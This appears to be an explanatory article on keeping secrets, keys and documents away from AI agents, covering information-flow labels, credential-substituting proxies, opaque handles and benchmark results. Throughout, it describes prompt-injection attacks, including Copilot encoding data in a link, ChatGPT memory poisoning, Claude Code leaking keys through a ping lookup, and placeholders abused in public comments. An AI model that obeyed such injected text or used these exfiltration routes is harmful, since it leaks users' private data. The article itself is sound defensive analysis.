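# Letting AI agents work on sensitive data without seeing it

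## What does it mean for an agent to use data it never sees?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, like searching a mailbox or sending a message, until it finishes a task. Agents often handle data that the model doesn't need to read, such as a password that opens an account, a contract to forward to a lawyer, or a medical record to file. In these cases, an engineer can let ordinary software store and move the data while the model only decides what should happen to it. Most of the ideas behind this come from computer security research of the 1970s and 1980s, which dealt with classified files and shared computers. Researchers have since adapted them to agents, whose decisions nobody can fully predict.

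### The agent loop

The only information a model has about a task is what its context contains. The context consists of the instructions, conversation and tool results the model receives at a given step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the usual loop fills that context. The agent sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to call a named tool with given arguments. The surrounding program makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for its next reply. The planner is the part of the agent that selects which tool to call next, and it includes this model.

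In the basic version of this loop, every tool result enters the model's context. But the model doesn't execute the tools itself. The software between the model and each tool can store a result and give the model only an opaque handle, a reference that the model can pass to another tool but that reveals nothing about the stored value.

Suppose an agent must send every employee this month's payslip and list anyone paid below the legal minimum. It can send the payslips without reading them, because it makes the same calls whatever the amounts are: fetch Ana's payslip, email it to Ana, fetch Ben's, email it to Ben. Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent, because one fixed sequence of calls solves it for all possible data. Making the list is harder, because something has to compare each salary with the minimum, and the result decides which names go on the list. Even if the model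 never reads a salary, anyone who sees the list learns that the people on it earn less than the minimum.

### Where a secret goes once a model has read it

If the payroll agent runs the plain loop, all the salaries enter its context. If a company hosts the model remotely, that company receives the salaries, and receives them again at each further step. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, raise the same worry about coding agents, which often have access to an entire project folder, including passwords and keys. An organisation may well have allowed the agent to read the records without allowing the hosting company to receive them. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, treat these as separate permissions, so access to a record does not include authority to pass it to a hosted service.

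Secrets are also copied into agents' logs and messages. Agents of the OpenClaw type, which users install on their own machines, keep a log file of every tool call with its full arguments. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), the agent can read the disk that holds this log, so a password once used as an argument stays there in plain text, and the agent sees it again whenever a later request opens the file. Where several agents share a task, they also write secrets into their messages to one another. The benchmark *AgentLeak* (2026) measured this over 4,979 runs with five commercial models, on tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. An audit of the final answers alone would have missed most of the privacy violations. The violation rate was 27.2% for final answers, compared with 57.8% for inter-agent messages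 and shared memory together, and 68.8% for the messages alone.

The model can also copy anything in its context into the arguments of a later call, sometimes by mistake. Costa and colleagues point out that models misread a user's intentions and make unnecessary calls even when all the data come from trusted sources, so the payroll agent might attach Ben's payslip to Ana's email even without an attacker. An attacker can cause the same leak through prompt injection, which is text placed in data that a model reads and written so that the model obeys it as an instruction.

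*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) collects eleven attacks on real products, several of which stole data this way. In one, the attacker sent a Microsoft 365 Copilot user a message with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary, the instructions made Copilot look for private data and encode them in a harmless-looking link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked it. In another, injected text planted instructions in the long-term memory of the ChatGPT app for macOS, which from then on sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

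Filtering the agent's final output does not solve this. Ma and Schmid (2026) argue in *SecureClaw* that once plain text enters a system an attacker controls, a later check cannot stop the attacker from re-encoding it and sending it through another channel. Odersky and colleagues note that checking permissions one action at a time leaves a similar gap, because an agent may read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in another.

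### Honest, misled and hostile models

Whether a design is good enough depends on what its builders assume about the model. The mildest assumption is that the model is honest but makes mistakes. In that case, nobody is trying to steal the payslips, and checking each attachment against its recipient would catch the mix-up between Ana and Ben.

Costa and colleagues consider a more demanding case, in which injected text misleads the model. They trust the user, the model and the agent's configuration, and they assume that outsiders cannot read what passes between agent and model. The attacker can alter data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some calls. In the payroll office, an employee might use a timesheet's comment field to tell the agent to send all payslips to a certain address. One defence is a second, quarantined model that can read the timesheet but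 cannot call tools. Under their assumptions, it does no harm if the company hosting the model sees the salaries.

The strictest assumption is that the model or its provider is hostile. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, consider an adversary who sees everything the model receives, controls everything it produces and also runs some of the outside services the agent uses. Odersky and colleagues likewise allow for a cloud-hosted model that cooperates fully with an attacker. Under this assumption, a salary in the model's context has already leaked, and a quarantined model hosted by the same company does not protect it. Odersky and colleagues let only an optional local model process classified text. Stanley and colleagues treat the provider as another outside party, which may receive a piece of data only with the user's agreement.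 Their guarantee does not cover anything the user types into the request, so a user who wants to keep an age private would need to ask "given my age, am I eligible to vote?" without stating the number.

All of these designs require trust in some software. Ma and Schmid's design relies on the software that stores the protected values, checks requests and carries them out. The design by Odersky and colleagues relies on a compiler, a code library and the system that runs the checked code. The advantage of these designs is predictability. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a guard that decides correctly 99% of the time leaves an attacker the remaining 1% to exploit, and a language model used as a guard can at best be right most of the time. Encrypted computation and secure hardware address a different problem. They hide data from whoever runs the machine but do not stop an agent from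 sending the data to the wrong person.

### Labels and how they combine

If the model doesn't decide where a salary may go, something else must. Conventional access control limits who may open a file but doesn't control what happens to the contents afterward. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) proposed attaching a security class to every piece of data and setting rules for where each class may flow. Recent work on agents calls these classes labels. A label may list who is allowed to read a piece of data or record how far its source can be trusted. Information flow control is the set of rules that use labels to determine where data, and anything derived from it, may go.

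Labels need an ordering, written X ⊑ Y, which means that information labelled X may flow to a place labelled Y. When labels are lists of permitted readers, X ⊑ Y holds if everyone on list Y is also on list X, because a document can safely move to a smaller audience but not to a larger one. For example, {A, B, C} ⊑ {B, C}, but not the other way round.

Labels also need a rule for mixtures, the join, written ⊔. Costa and colleagues give a small case. Users A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Anything derived from both, such as the two texts pasted together, gets the label

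{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A was never allowed to see the second document, and D was never allowed to see the first. The label {B} would also be safe, but it would shut C out for no reason. The join is by definition the least restrictive label that respects both originals. Denning showed that the rule follows from consistency. Suppose a policy allowed a program to store a + b somewhere but forbade it to store a there. Anyone could then set b to zero and run the permitted program, which would store a in the forbidden place. Any location allowed to receive a combination of data must therefore be allowed to receive each part.

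In the payroll case, Ana's payslip carries the label {Ana, Payroll} and Ben's carries {Ben, Payroll}. Whether Ana earns less than the legal minimum depends on Ana's salary and the minimum, which is public, so the answer keeps the label {Ana, Payroll}. A list of everyone who earns less than the minimum depends on all the salaries, and joining their labels leaves only {Payroll}. The list contains no amounts, but its label is stricter than any single payslip's because the list reveals something about every salary.

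Trust labels combine in a similar way, so a text that draws on both a trusted and an untrusted source counts as untrusted. These labels are mainly used to stop injected instructions, whereas lists of readers protect secrets.

### Following labels to the exits

Taint tracking carries labels from inputs to outputs while a program runs. In Costa and colleagues' version, the result of a tool call receives the join of the labels on the call itself, its arguments and everything the tool may have read. A program can also be checked before it runs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, another early paper, described a procedure for this and called it simple enough for most compilers of the time.

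Tracking becomes much coarser when a model is part of the computation. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context shaped a reply, so the cautious rule labels the reply with the join of all the labels in the context. After the payroll agent has read Ana's and Ben's payslips, its context carries the label {Payroll}, and so does every message it then composes. If it now tries to email Ana a copy of her own payslip, the check blocks the email because Ana is not on the list. This is over-tainting, the spread of restrictive labels to so much data that permitted work stops. If each payslip had stayed outside the context, in a variable with its own label, the email would have gone through. Keeping data away from the model can thus let an agent do more under the same rules, as well as leak less.

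The checks take place at sinks, the points where data leave the protected system. An email can be sent only if everyone who will receive it is permitted to read what it contains. Finding all the receivers takes care. Stanley and colleagues note that an email discloses its contents to the email provider as well as the addressee, and that saving a file to cloud storage discloses its contents to the storage company. Finding all the sinks is harder. One attack described by Christodorescu and colleagues used the coding agent Claude Code, which asked for approval before many network commands but let `ping`, which tests a connection, run freely. Injected text caused the agent to read secret keys and put them into the address that `ping` looked up, and the lookup carried them to the attacker.

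Whether the model's own context counts as a sink depends on the assumptions made about the model. Stanley and colleagues count it as one because the model's provider is an outside party. Costa and colleagues check only before tool calls, though they mention that a stricter deployment could also check before each query to the model. A salary with the same labels could therefore enter the context freely under Costa and colleagues' rules but need the user's permission under Stanley and colleagues' rules.

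### Letting some information out on purpose

Strict labels would permanently confine the list of underpaid employees to Payroll, so someone has to make an exception before a labour inspector can receive it. Such an exception is called declassification, a deliberate, recorded release of some information from a protected value. Ma and Schmid build it into their system. When their agent fetches an invoice, the model receives a handle and a short summary, in their example "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". The model therefore sees the amount without seeing the invoice itself. Claims that an agent works on data without seeing them often involve a release of this kind, and it matters how much information is released.

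The payroll flag can release very little information, just one yes or no per employee, but only if the question is fixed. An agent that can choose the threshold could keep asking with different numbers, and sixteen answers are enough to determine any whole-number salary below 65,536. A short answer can also have serious consequences. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may answer only yes or no when asked whether a draft is approved for release. The answer carries almost no information, but it can lead to a confidential document being sent outside the organisation.

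### Two standards of secrecy

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied the strongest standard in common use, noninterference. Their original version concerns groups of users on a shared system. Let w be any sequence of commands, and let w − G be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with a user u if, for every w,

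what u sees after w = what u sees after w − G.

Applied to secrets, noninterference means that nothing an observer sees depends on them. Suppose two companies have the same staff but different salaries, and an observer can read only the mail server's record of senders and recipients. An agent that only sends out payslips satisfies noninterference, because it leaves the same record at both companies. Publishing a list of underpaid employees violates it, because the two companies' lists will differ. Better engineering can't change that, since the difference between the lists is the information the user asked for.

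Most agents that track labels at run time aim for a weaker guarantee. Costa and colleagues prove that their basic tracking loop can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers direct copying of secrets but not what an observer can infer from which actions the agent took. Let g be the effect of one particular course of action on stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two data stores with the same public data but possibly different secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public data. Because the definition holds g fixed, it doesn't cover whether different secrets would have led the agent to act differently.

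An agent could exploit this gap and still satisfy the definition. Suppose it sends a fixed message, "please contact the payroll office", only to underpaid employees. It copies no salaries, but the mail record now shows who is underpaid. Denning had already described this kind of leak, in which a secret determines what happens without being copied, and named it implicit flow. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because full noninterference would cripple the agent. It would in essence forbid any call that might write to a public place after any call that might have read a secret. They also cite as precedent web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, which make the same compromise.

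### What AgentDojo measures

Many of the systems that use these ideas report results on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to test agents against prompt injection. It simulates four settings: an office suite with email and calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Its 97 user tasks are ordinary errands such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Its injection tasks are attackers' goals, of which there were 27 in the first version and 36 by the later count of Costa and colleagues. The benchmark pairs each user task with each injection task in the same setting, which gave 629 cases at first. It then inspects the simulated environment to see whether the agent completed the user task and whether the attack succeeded.

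Many of those goals involve manipulating the agent into transferring money, booking the most expensive hotel in Paris or posting a phishing link. Some concern secrecy, such as sending a security code to an outside address, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks with such conspicuously sensitive goals rarely succeeded even against undefended agents. The benchmark also has no confidentiality labels, so Costa and colleagues had to infer them, for instance by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. If a secret reaches only the model provider or a log file, nothing changes in the simulated world, so the benchmark does not count the leak against the agent.

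A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo while the agent still leaks private data. Ma and Schmid ran several defences on both AgentDojo and AgentLeak, using the small model GPT-4o mini. One of them, DRIFT, restricts which tools an agent may call and with what parameters. It cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 31.48% to 2.38%. On AgentLeak, an agent using DRIFT still leaked private data in 72.18% of cases, compared with 93.95% for an agent with no defence.

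## How can an agent use a password or key it cannot read?

Passwords and access keys are the easiest sensitive data to keep from a model. An agent may need a key to log in to a payroll service or a code repository, but its plan doesn't depend on the key's characters. Other software can therefore hold the key and add it to requests after they leave the agent. This technique is called credential substitution. OpenAI already offers it, as do Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, and OpenClaw, an agent that users install themselves.

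### What happened to keys placed in prompts

The security company Dragos tested what can happen to a key once it is in a prompt. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the company put trackable bait in two million prompts to AI services. The bait included web links and working keys to empty accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, so nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys. Each secret went into only one request (McDaniel, 2026, *Dragos Canary Study*), so any later use of it identified the route by which it had leaked.

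*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos sent the prompts between July and November 2026. Dragos found intruders stealing data from three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the intruders took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. The hosts were processing real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied those too.

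Many services offer Zero Data Retention, a setting under which they should not keep a customer's prompts. Some of the stolen requests used this setting, according to the Chinese-language news digest *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). McDaniel, whose employer sells software that keeps secrets out of prompts, says one AI lab extracted secret links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked this way. A prompt may also pass through several intermediaries on its way to a model, and each can read all of it. OpenRouter, one such intermediary, removed three hosts from its service and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

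The study shows how soon thieves try the keys they find, but not how often real agents expose keys, because Dragos put the keys into the prompts deliberately. If the prompts had contained placeholders, the intruders would have stolen useless strings. The bait links would still have leaked, because substitution protects only the secrets that someone has registered.

### One request, before and after the proxy

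Suppose the payroll agent has to fetch Ana's payslip from an outside service that requires a key. The steps below use "custom secrets", an experimental feature described in Docker's *Manage credentials*.

The user first stores the key on their own computer, outside the sandbox, which is the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. The user also names the site that may receive the key and the header that should carry it. (Headers are the labelled lines at the top of a web request.) Inside the sandbox, Docker's software sets a variable such as `PAYROLL_KEY` to a random placeholder. The model writes a command that refers to this variable, and the sandbox sends out this request:

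```
GET /payslips/ana HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payroll.example
Authorization: Bearer sbx-cs-8d41f0
```

The request then reaches a proxy, a program that runs on the user's computer but outside the sandbox. The proxy checks that the request is going to a site registered for this placeholder and that the placeholder is in a permitted header. If so, it inserts the real key and forwards the request:

```
GET /payslips/ana HTTP/1.1
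Host: api.payroll.example
Authorization: Bearer pk-live-5512c9e7
```

The payroll service handles this like any other request. Before the reply enters the sandbox, the proxy searches it for the key and masks any copy it finds. A copy could come back if, for example, the service rejected the request with an error message that repeated the headers. The agent then receives the payslip, and the key has stayed out of the model's context and the agent's log of tool calls.

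To insert a key, the proxy must read and change requests that the agent's programs encrypt. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes one way to do this. The proxy creates its own certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity, and OpenClaw configures the agent's programs to trust them. A program encrypts its request for the proxy, which decrypts it, replaces a placeholder with the key, and encrypts it again for the real site. Some programs accept only a specific certificate from a site and would reject the proxy's. OpenClaw can pass their connections through without decrypting them, but then it can't insert the key, so the site receives the useless placeholder.

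Suppose a prompt injection in a timesheet tells the agent to send the key to an attacker's site. The agent can send only the placeholder. Docker's proxy doesn't exchange it for the key because the attacker's site is not registered, and OpenClaw's proxy blocks the request. OpenClaw's placeholder is an encrypted value that only the proxy can turn back into the key, so it is useless to the attacker even if a program bypasses the proxy and opens its own connection.

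### Why keys suit this treatment

An agent makes the same calls to log in whichever valid key it uses, so logging in is what Costa and colleagues call a data-independent task. The only information the model gets is whether the service accepted the key.

A key also has a short, stable list of permitted readers, usually just the service that issued it, so the user can write the rule once. Salaries are harder to handle this way because the people allowed to see them may change from task to task. Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw uses reference IDs to apply the placeholder idea to whole documents, but a fixed list of sites is enough for keys.

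### How OpenAI, Docker and OpenClaw differ

OpenAI's hosted shell, which lets a model run commands in a container on OpenAI's servers, offers substitution through a feature called domain secrets. The table compares it with the other two.

| | OpenAI | Docker | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the real key | OpenAI, while the container is in use | The user's own computer | The machine that runs OpenClaw's central program |
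| Default setting | No network access; the developer must list sites and keys | Proxy on for built-in agents; the user only has to store a key | Proxy off |
| Where the key can go | Authorization headers, for approved sites | Authentication headers or headers the user chooses, for approved sites | Addresses, headers and bodies of requests, for exact host names |
| Copies of the key in replies | No filter described | Proxy masks custom secrets only | No protection |

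With OpenAI's hosted shell, an administrator first approves a list of sites for the whole organisation. The developer then chooses sites from that list for each container and can attach a key to a site. The model and the container receive only a name such as `$API_KEY`, and a helper program inserts the real value, which protects the key from a misled model. The key is not protected from a hostile provider, because the developer has to send the real value to OpenAI in the request that sets up the container. OpenAI states that its servers do not retain it.

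Developers who run an agent in their own environment have to arrange substitution themselves. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends sending requests through an outside proxy that adds the keys. It warns that a secrets manager, a program that stores keys securely, is not enough if other software later copies a key into the agent's environment, where code the agent writes can read it. The key that connects the environment to OpenAI remains readable there in any case, so OpenAI limits the damage by making that key useless for anything else.

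Docker requires the least work from its users. It has built-in settings for several services, including GitHub, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For these, the proxy overwrites the authentication header of every encrypted request to the service's sites, without looking for a placeholder. Any program in the sandbox can therefore make requests with the user's key, including a malicious package that the agent installed by mistake. A stored key is also available to every local sandbox unless the user restricts it to one. Docker names several gaps, including that the proxy inserts no keys into unencrypted requests and forwards those requests with whatever credentials the program has added. Add-on packages can also opt out of protection for OAuth, a sign-in method that issues temporary tokens, and the real token then enters the sandbox.

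Until OpenClaw's users switch the proxy on, the agent's commands don't receive protected keys in any form. Users can also save a value as "agent-readable", and OpenClaw then gives it to commands as plain text that the agent can print or send. A user in a hurry could easily choose this option, because it works without the proxy. Even when the proxy is on, it substitutes keys only for commands that OpenClaw's central program runs itself, not for commands in OpenClaw's sandboxes or on remote machines.

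A user who types a key into the chat puts it in the model's context. OpenClaw avoids this by letting the agent ask for a missing key by name and give a reason. The user then types the key into a masked field, and it goes directly into the store.

These accounts come from the makers' own documentation and describe how the products should behave. They are not results of attacks on them.

### Misusing a key without reading it

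Substitution hides a key's characters from the agent, but the agent can still do everything the key permits. If the payroll key can change bank details as well as fetch payslips, injected text could cause the agent to redirect Ana's salary. The proxy would insert the key because the request would go to the approved site with a placeholder in the approved header. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge a similar case, in which a user lets a program call a particular AI model through the proxy. The choice of model is only a default, so the program can use the key for any other model or operation that the key allows.

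The service that issues the key has to limit what the key can do. A key that can only read payslips cannot be used to redirect a salary, whatever the agent requests. OpenAI tells developers which few permissions to give an application's key and advises a separate project for each application. If a service offers only keys with full access, substitution can't make up for the missing limits.

Other data can also leak through an approved site. GitHub, for example, hosts both companies' private code and public pages that anyone with an account can create. An agent with access to GitHub could therefore copy payslips to a page that an attacker reads, without sending anything to an unapproved site. OpenAI advises developers to approve only sites that attackers cannot use this way, which would rule out many of the sites that agents most need.

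OpenClaw's default is looser. Each key can go only to its own sites, but a request without a placeholder can go anywhere. Users can add a list of approved sites for all traffic, but a program that ignores the proxy settings can bypass it. OpenClaw's developers therefore treat the list as a secondary safeguard.

### When an approved site returns the key

A site that receives a key can send it back. OpenAI's example has the model send a key to httpbin, a public test service that replies with the headers it received, and asks the model to report what it sees. OpenAI says that real keys do not appear in what the model can read, but it doesn't explain how it handles a reply that contains one. One version of the example asks only for a status code and tells the model never to print headers or secret values, but a model misled by injected text might not follow that instruction.

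Docker's filter is a stronger protection because it doesn't depend on the model. It recognises the key in its original form and in three common encodings. If a reply arrives in pieces or in a format the proxy can't decode, the proxy withholds it and returns an error. Docker warns that the filter offers no guarantee. It would miss a key that a service split across two fields, for instance, and it doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSocket connections, which stay open for continuous exchange. It also checks only for custom secrets, not for keys stored for the built-in services.

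A proxy can also leak a key by inserting it into the wrong part of a request. OpenClaw's proxy replaces placeholders in the body of a request, because some services expect a key there. On a site where users publish text, a misled agent could write a public comment containing the placeholder for that site's key. The proxy would replace the placeholder with the real key before sending the request, and anyone could then read the key on the page. Docker avoids this leak by inserting keys only into headers.

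### Keys that never leave the machine

The method works only if a program sends its key to a website, and many keys aren't used that way. A program that calls AWS, for example, normally uses its secret key to compute a signature for each request and doesn't send the key itself. If the program has only a placeholder, it computes a wrong signature, and the request contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace. The method also fails when a program needs a key to decrypt a file on disk. The proxy handles only web traffic, so the real key would have to be in the sandbox.

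Some sites expect a header that contains the user name and password joined together and encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. A proxy that searches for the placeholder would miss it once it is encoded. OpenClaw's proxy decodes this one kind of header, inserts the key and encodes the result again, but it leaves other base64 text unchanged.

For signatures, the alternative is to do the whole computation where the agent can't reach it. Programmers have long done this with SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, whose keys can also sign changes to code. A helper program called an SSH agent (which is not an AI agent) holds the private key and signs whatever other programs submit to it. By default, Docker connects its sandboxes to the SSH agent on the user's computer, although some add-on packages must request the connection. Programs in the sandbox can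 then obtain signatures without being able to read or copy the key, but they can still misuse it by requesting signatures the user would not have wanted.

Substitution also doesn't protect the data that a key unlocks. In the payroll example, the model never sees the key, but the proxy returns Ana's payslip as readable text, which enters the model's context like any other tool result.

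## How can an agent pass on documents it cannot read?

An opaque handle can stand in for Ana's payslip much as a placeholder stands in for a key. A document's permitted readers can change from task to task, so the system has to decide who may receive the contents each time an agent uses the handle.

### Handles in smart-home apps

*FlowFence* (Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues, 2016) is such a system for smart-home apps. One of the paper's examples is an app that unlocks the front door when it recognises a face. The app needs the camera to see who is there and the internet to tell the owner whether the door is open. With ordinary permissions for both, it could also upload the pictures.

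Developers who use FlowFence split an app into two parts. Functions that work on sensitive data run in sandboxes and can reach the outside world only through a trusted interface. The rest of the app decides which function to run next, but it handles only opaque references. The door app then works like this:

1. One function takes a picture. FlowFence stores it under the label "camera" and returns a handle.
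2. The app passes this handle, and another for the state of the door, to the recognition function. FlowFence opens both handles inside a clean sandbox and gives the sandbox both labels.
3. The function recognises the face and asks the trusted interface to unlock the door. The interface finds that the user has approved flows from the camera and the door sensor to the lock, so it opens the door.
4. A malicious function takes the camera handle and tries to send the picture to a website. Nobody has approved a flow from the camera to the internet, so the interface refuses.

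The handles hide even the size and type of the data, and whether the function failed, so code outside the sandboxes can't make a choice that depends on the secret. A function could still leak information through the time it takes to return, which Fernandes and colleagues left out of scope. FlowFence doesn't track data inside a function, so whatever a function returns carries the labels of everything it read. In an app that is badly divided into functions, this causes over-tainting, where results carry labels for data they don't depend on.

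Fernandes and colleagues converted three existing apps with modest overhead. The apps' average length grew from 232 to 332 lines, and the door app took 4.9% longer to recognise a face and unlock the door.

A programmer writes the outer part of a smart-home app in advance and knows what each handle will contain. An AI agent instead chooses its steps during the task, often based on what it has just fetched, so knowing only that a document exists may not be enough.

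### Reading an invoice

Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw adapts handles for AI agents. (Adversa AI, a security company, publishes an unrelated tool with the same name.) Ma and Schmid assume that an attacker may control the whole agent, including the model's output, so they place four trusted components outside it: a gateway, a data store, a policy engine and an executor. None of these relies on a language model to enforce the rules.

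Suppose a user asks the agent to send vendor A's invoice to the accounts department. The agent requests the invoice from the gateway, which puts it in the store and returns a reference ID, say `DOC_REF_7`. The gateway also returns the short planning summary, "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday".

The store keeps a record for each ID of who requested the document, the session, the document's version, when the ID expires and which destinations may receive the contents. The agent can copy the ID into its notes or a message to another agent. Only the trusted components can exchange the ID for the invoice, and they check the record first, so someone who finds the ID in an old log cannot use it to get the invoice.

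### Sending it to the right person

To send the invoice, the agent first proposes the action, a step that Ma and Schmid call PREVIEW. The gateway writes the proposal in a fixed format that includes every detail affecting the outcome, such as the recipient, the channel and the version of the document. It then computes a digest,

h = HMAC-SHA256(k, request),

which is a short code that depends on a secret key k and on every character of the request. The policy engine decides whether to allow this exact request. If it does, the agent receives an approval that contains the digest, the time and a number that works only once. A cryptographic seal, made with a second secret key, protects the approval from changes.

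In the second step, COMMIT, the agent submits the request and the approval to the executor, the only component that can send anything. The executor computes the digest again from the request it received. It checks that the two digests match, that the seal is genuine, and that the approval is recent and unused. If the policy requires the user's confirmation, the executor checks for that too. It looks up the invoice and sends it only after all these checks pass.

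Now suppose that injected text causes the agent to change the recipient after approval. With made-up digests, the two requests might look like this:

```
Approved:   email DOC_REF_7 (v1) to accounts@firm.example      5b1e...
Submitted:  email DOC_REF_7 (v1) to billing@attacker.example   c94a...
```

The digests differ, so the executor refuses. The agent can't make an approval for the new digest, because it doesn't have the key for the seal. It can propose the attacker's address openly, but then the policy engine has to approve that address. It can't reuse the old approval either, even to send the invoice to the accounts department twice.

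Ma and Schmid attacked this procedure in 25 ways, including changed recipients, damaged seals, expired approvals and replays. The executor rejected all 25 and accepted four legitimate requests. They proved that an attacker's chance of success is at most the chance of forging a seal plus the chance of finding two requests with the same digest. Both are negligible with standard cryptography. The proof assumes that the executor controls every way of sending data and that the fixed format leaves out nothing that matters. If a developer left an email's blind-copy field out of the format, for example, the agent could add a hidden recipient after approval.

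### Why the agent gets a summary

An agent can complete far fewer tasks when its data are completely opaque. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) hid private values in the text that agents send to a model's provider, then gave four models the same 200 synthetic tasks. When a generic word such as `PATH` replaced each value, every model completed 2.5% of the tasks. When the placeholders also named the type of value, the models completed between 20.5% and 38.5%.

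Their own system, SlotGuard, keeps more of the structure. It turns `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder but hides that it concerns Bob's layoff. The models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks with these references, compared with 93.5% to 100% with the original values.

SecureClaw's summaries release more than this. Fixed rules keep up to eight fields or items from each container, such as a list or record, and cut each text field at 512 characters. They also replace email addresses, bank account numbers and web links with aliases. The limits apply to each part separately, so they don't cap the summary's total length.

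To test which sensitive details affect the summaries, Ma and Schmid compared summaries of 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive place. Changing an ordinary email address, account number or link never changed the summary. The summary always changed when the difference was in free text within the first 512 characters, a subject line, one of the first eight items in a list, or the name of a company in a transaction. Overall, the summaries differed for 35 pairs, or 28.7%. That share depends on which pairs the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how much of a typical document an agent would see.

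The cut-off limits how much text reaches the model, regardless of how sensitive that text is. A short letter could therefore reach the model in full, except for the parts replaced by aliases, and a payslip stored as plain text could reveal the salary.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a narrower form of declassification, in which trusted code releases only small values of a fixed type, such as a date range, a file path or an approval number. The code checks each value and ties it to one destination field, while longer text can stay behind a handle. In the invoice example, the code could release the due date without the description of what the company bought. The agent could then schedule the payment, but it couldn't say which invoice was for the printer.

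### The guarantee with and without summaries

Ma and Schmid prove separate theorems for handles alone and for handles with summaries. In both, an attacker who controls the agent chooses two possible secrets, the system stores one of them, and the attacker tries to tell which one was stored.

With handles alone, the attacker sees a random ID and harmless details such as the type of data and the expiry time, which are the same for both secrets. The only way to learn more is to guess a valid ID. If IDs are κ bits long, N of them are active and the attacker makes q guesses, the advantage this gives is at most

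q × N / 2^κ,

plus a negligible term if software generates the IDs from a secret key. With 128-bit IDs, a million active handles and a trillion guesses, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

With summaries, the bound gains a term for every document the agent reads. Let D(v) be the summary of a value v, and let Δ measure how far apart two summaries are, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. For m reads, where v₀ᵢ and v₁ᵢ are the two possible secrets behind read i, the attacker's advantage is at most

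Δ(D(v₀₁), D(v₁₁)) + … + Δ(D(v₀ₘ), D(v₁ₘ)) + 2 × (the bound for handles alone),

with the sum of the Δ terms capped at 1.

The rules for making summaries are deterministic, so each Δ is either 0 or 1. If two invoices differ only after the 512th character of a long description, Δ is 0 and the difference stays as well hidden as with handles alone. If they differ in an amount that the summary shows, Δ is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee, since the attacker can read the amount. Even then, the agent can't send the full invoice without approval, and its messages to other agents can't contain more of the invoice than the summary does.

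All of SecureClaw's benchmark results come from the version with summaries, because many benchmark tasks require the agent to read some text. Ma and Schmid do not report how many tasks an agent can complete under the stronger theorem's conditions.

### Results on three benchmarks

Ma and Schmid compared SecureClaw with an undefended agent and several other defences on AgentDojo, AgentLeak and Agent Security Bench. The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model.

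*AgentLeak* is the benchmark most relevant to confidentiality. Each of its 1,000 scenarios has a set of private fields, typically 29, of which the task needs about three. *AgentLeak* counts a leak whenever one of the other fields appears in a monitored channel, even in a message between two agents of the same system. This is stricter than only keeping secrets from outsiders. Software searches for planted markers and known formats, such as credit card numbers. A language model then looks for paraphrases, which made up 82% of the leaks in the original study.

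The AgentLeak figures below come from 496 scenarios that include an attack, and the AgentDojo figures cover the whole benchmark.

| Measure | No defence | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLeak: cases with any leak | 93.95% | 3.23% |
| AgentLeak: leaks in final answers | 33.47% | 3.02% |
| AgentLeak: leaks in messages between agents | 92.74% | 0.20% |
| AgentLeak: leaks in shared memory | 51.61% | 0% |
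| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 31.48% | 0.64% |
| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | 70.10% | 60.82% |

With the protection, the agent completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, down from 68. Some of those completions depend on trusted code that replaces aliases such as `EMAIL_REF_3` with real addresses when the agent calls a tool. In a separate set of runs, the agent completed 55 ordinary tasks with this replacement and 45 without it.

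Faramesh, another defence in the comparison, checks the agent's actions but leaves the data inside the agent. An agent using it leaked at the same rate as the undefended agent on each of AgentLeak's three channels.

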